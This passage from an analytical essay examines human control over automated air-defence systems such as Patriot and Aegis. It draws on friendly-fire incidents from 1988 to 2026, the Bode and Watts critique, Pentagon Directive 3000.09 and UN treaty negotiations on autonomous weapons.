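The comparison has weaknesses. The evidence about the Army includes investigations of what crews did in combat, while much of the evidence about the Navy comes from a training manual, which shows what the Navy wanted its sailors to do. The two systems also had different jobs. Ballistic missiles, Patriot's main targets in 2003, leave little time for discussion, and a warship has room for a much larger team than a Patriot shelter does. Some of the apparent difference in attitude may therefore come from the work itself.

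The Vincennes shootdown is the only Navy accident in the comparison. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified Flight 655 as a climbing civilian aircraft. Aegis recorded the climb and a civilian transponder code, but it could not determine the aircraft's type. Their wording therefore overstates the extent to which the crew overruled a computer that had the right answer.

USS Gettysburg fired on two Navy jets the month after the comparison came out. If the Navy's typical weakness were too little trust in the machine, its crews should mostly err by disregarding correct information on their screens. The Gettysburg case partly fits the description of a service that relies on people, since the crew labelled the jets as missiles and the captain decided to fire. But investigators also criticised overreliance on the ship's technology, and the sailors on watch wrongly believed their IFF was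 working.

The 1991 manual's general warning about IFF was of little use to a crew on watch who did not know about that evening's faults. Seck (2025), in *Five minutes of chaos*, reports that the investigation found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Hawley made a similar complaint about the Army.

The Gettysburg shootdown weakens any suggestion that leaving more of the decision to people protects them against automation bias, because everyone on a large team can make the same mistake when they share the same displays and incomplete briefing. But one shootdown cannot disprove a claim about how two services generally behave, and Kahn and colleagues had already written that neither approach eliminates accidents.

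### The argument that control has become "meaning-less"

Bode and Watts make the broader criticism that people debating autonomous weapons usually treat air-defence systems as unproblematic, because the systems operate within strict limits and a person can override them. At least 89 militaries use such systems. Bode and Watts examined the automated features of 28 air-defence systems, then looked closely at four sets of failures: the Vincennes shootdown, the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, and Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, an airliner shot down over Ukraine in 2014.

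Their title has two meanings. One is that human control lacks significance when the system is too fast and too complex for the operator to weigh its decisions. The other is that human control has come to mean less over time, as each upgrade automates another task and reduces the operator's role.

Like Hawley, they argue that supervising a computer is harder than it looks, and stress that the operator also loses track of how the computer reaches its decisions. Patriot used more than 3.5 million lines of code to manage an air battle, so a soldier could not follow its workings in detail.

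For control to be meaningful, Bode and Watts say, an operator needs:

- a working understanding of how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses
- enough knowledge of the surrounding situation
- the capacity to question the computer's choice instead of over-trusting it

The operator should also be able to call off an attack. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fell short on all three conditions. They were nearly cut off from other units and had been trained to trust a label whose criteria they did not know.

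After such accidents, armed forces changed some procedures, but states kept adding automated features even though experts knew the problems well. Bode and Watts's most original claim is that, in doing so, states came to accept a very small role for the operator as normal without ever openly deciding to. That unspoken standard could weaken any treaty that requires "meaningful human control", because governments could point to existing air defences as examples of such control.

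The argument is strongest on Patriot and weaker on some of the other cases. The Vincennes crew had several minutes and accurate data, but believed what a colleague said over the readout. Bode and Watts also get a crucial fact wrong, writing that the ship's instruments correctly showed Flight 655 descending when the airliner was climbing.

They acknowledge that they did not know whether the Iranian unit that shot down Flight 752 was in automatic mode. Iranian investigators say the operator classified the target himself and fired without permission. If so, he had more control over the weapon than his orders allowed, and a rule giving operators more control would not have saved the airliner.

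Choosing cases in which something went wrong also means the study can show that human control can fail, but not how often. A crew that looks at a doubtful track and holds fire seldom becomes the subject of an inquiry. Alpha Battery held fire on such a track in 2003, using the same system and despite an order to launch, so human control of Patriot was not always meaningless. Whether it was meaningful depended on how much time the crew had and how they used it.

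Some remedies for bad labels also carry risks. The British inquiry into the Tornado wanted much narrower criteria for classifying a track as a missile. Bode and Watts point out that if designers define a target too precisely, the computer may fail to recognise a real missile that flies a little slower than expected or comes from an unusual angle.

### When there is no time to ask

Hawley is one of Bode and Watts's main sources, but he does not share their conclusion. He thinks near-autonomous operation is clearly necessary against a saturation attack, in which too many ballistic missiles arrive at once for people to deal with them one by one. He also warns that operators who distrust the automation may supervise it too closely and prevent it from stopping the attack, which is the opposite of the mistake made by the crew that shot down the Tornado.

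In an invented example, eleven tracks labelled as ballistic missiles appear together, but one is a friendly jet. The crew has 40 seconds before it is too late to fire and needs 8 seconds to check each track, so it can check only five, picked at random. To be generous, assume that the crew's checks are always right and that the computer waits the full 40 seconds before firing on its own.

| Rule | Missiles nobody fires at | Chance of firing at the jet |
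|---|---|---|
| Consent: fire only at tracks the crew approves | 10 × 6/11 ≈ 5.5 | 0% |
| Exception: fire at every track the crew does not reject | 0 | 6/11 ≈ 55% |

With one missile and one jet, the crew could check both, and either rule would give the right result. The consent rule therefore does little harm on a quiet night but a great deal in a heavy attack. The exception rule is riskier in practice than in the table, because a real system may fire well before the last moment and leave the crew less time to reject anything.

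Missing an attack can be deadly. On 1 March 2026, early in the American war with Iran, an Iranian drone killed six US soldiers at an operations centre in the Kuwaiti port of Shuaiba, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. The article does not attribute the deaths to a slow approval process, so they are not evidence that human control caused the miss.

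An obvious compromise is to let the computer fire at ballistic missiles, which are very fast and carry no crew, but require human consent to fire at anything that might be an aircraft. This relies on the computer to tell the two apart. Patriot units used roughly this arrangement in 2003. The missiles that killed the F/A-18's pilot were aimed at what the system had labelled a ballistic missile, so the crew's freedom to treat aircraft more cautiously did not protect him.

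Much of the disagreement is about whether decisions made before an attack count as human control. Long before a missile appears, people choose which types of target the computer may engage, what area it covers and when it runs in automatic mode. Bode and Watts accept that such limits matter, but they think the decisive factor is what happens between the operator and the machine at the moment of firing. If they are right, no defence against a saturation attack can be under full human control, because nobody could examine each target in time.

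Their emphasis on the moment of firing is too strict for ballistic missiles, where the alternative may be to let most of them land. But the 2003 cases also show that decisions made in advance give people control only if the crew on duty knows what they were. The crew that fired on the Tornado did not know how broad the missile criteria were, and the officer who later ordered launchers to "ready" did not realise that the computer would then fire.

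### What the rules require

A 1987 provision of American law, quoted by Hawley, barred federal agencies from developing certain missile defences that could fire without an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". Bode and Watts treat Patriot as covered by the provision and point out that nobody has defined the phrase. But the quoted text concerns strategic defences against missiles early in their flight, whereas Patriot intercepts them near the end, so it is doubtful that the provision ever applied directly to Patriot.

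Hawley says that Patriot operated under a similar requirement for positive human control, but that the requirement had little effect on how the military designed or used the system. He writes that in practice officials could consider "a warm body at the system's control station" enough to meet it. The definition his team offered in 2006 would have been much harder to satisfy.

The main Pentagon policy on autonomy in weapon systems is Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. Most new autonomous weapons must go through a special review by senior officials, but the directive exempts operator-supervised systems that defend crewed bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks. It therefore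 allows control by exception for the kind of work that Patriot and Aegis do.

The directive also requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, feedback on what the system is doing, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements address what went wrong in 2003 more directly than the phrase about human judgement does, because an officer who understood that "ready" meant "fire" would have had a chance to exercise judgement.

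Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in 2013. Bode and Watts want a new treaty that requires such control and includes their three conditions.

In 2023 the treaty's members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement for a 2026 review conference, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The draft discussed in 2025 called for a ban on autonomous weapons that cannot be used in accordance with the laws of war, and for human judgement and control appropriate to the context over other autonomous weapons. Because the group works by consensus, a few governments can block stricter wording.

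The word "appropriate" has much the same effect in the UN draft as in the American directive. It allows an automatic defence against a missile that will land in thirty seconds, but it also lets a government call almost any arrangement appropriate. Bode and Watts's worry about unspoken standards is most persuasive here, because governments are likely to judge what is appropriate partly by what their air defences already do.

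### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Friendly fire in the 2026 Iran war is already part of this dispute, although the public evidence cannot yet support either side. Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait shortly after 7 a.m. local time on 2 March, and all six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" for the losses, which happened during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, and said the cause was under investigation.

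Air Data News pointed out that Central Command had not said whether the fire came from the ground or the air. Many readers would take "air defenses" to mean missile batteries on the ground, and Kuwait operates Patriot. New Lines Magazine recalled Patriot's 2003 shootdowns under a headline about the peril of AI systems, though it also warned that the cause might not come to light soon.

Two days later, the Wall Street Journal cited three people familiar with initial reports who instead blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine had similar information from its own sources. According to AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, one Kuwaiti jet is suspected of firing three missiles while responding to Iranian drones and hitting all three American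 jets.

This need not contradict Central Command, since fighters are part of a country's air defences. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* adds that missiles fired from another aircraft would help explain why everyone survived, which supports the account but doesn't prove it. The two news reports may also share some sources, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

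If the reports are right, the central question is why a pilot believed three F-15Es were enemies. It was unclear whether the American jets had their IFF on. A former pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that an F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft, and that a missing IFF reply would not have justified firing at jets that showed no hostile intent. The deaths at Shuaiba the day before had put Kuwaiti forces on edge.

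A controller or a data link could still have given the pilot a wrong identification, in which case automation might have played some part, but no public evidence establishes this. The three losses could also have come from a single error, if the pilot misidentified the formation once and fired all three missiles on that basis.

No detailed official explanation had replaced these accounts by the autumn. On 5 October, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still said only that friendly fire had destroyed the three jets over Kuwait. In December, Toropin's Associated Press report, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026), again attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences.

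### An F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz

On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 went down near the coast of Oman after Iranian drone and missile attacks on shipping and US forces. The pilot ejected and was in good condition. Two days later, Central Command gave the American military's first public explanation. Its preliminary assessment was that "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft had brought the jet down (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*).

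Slayton (2026) noted in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that it was unclear whether anything had directly hit the F-16. An unnamed American official told Toropin that American forces had fired on it. The same day, the Pentagon's chief spokesman announced that the department would now use "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire".

The Pentagon applies the new term "incorrect targeting" to any attack on its own or allied forces, including one in which a pilot misidentified another jet, so the term could easily mislead people into blaming a fault in a targeting system. To connect either the F-16 or the F-15Es with automated fire control, investigators would have to say what identification the attacker received, whether a person or a computer supplied it, and what the attacker did to check it.
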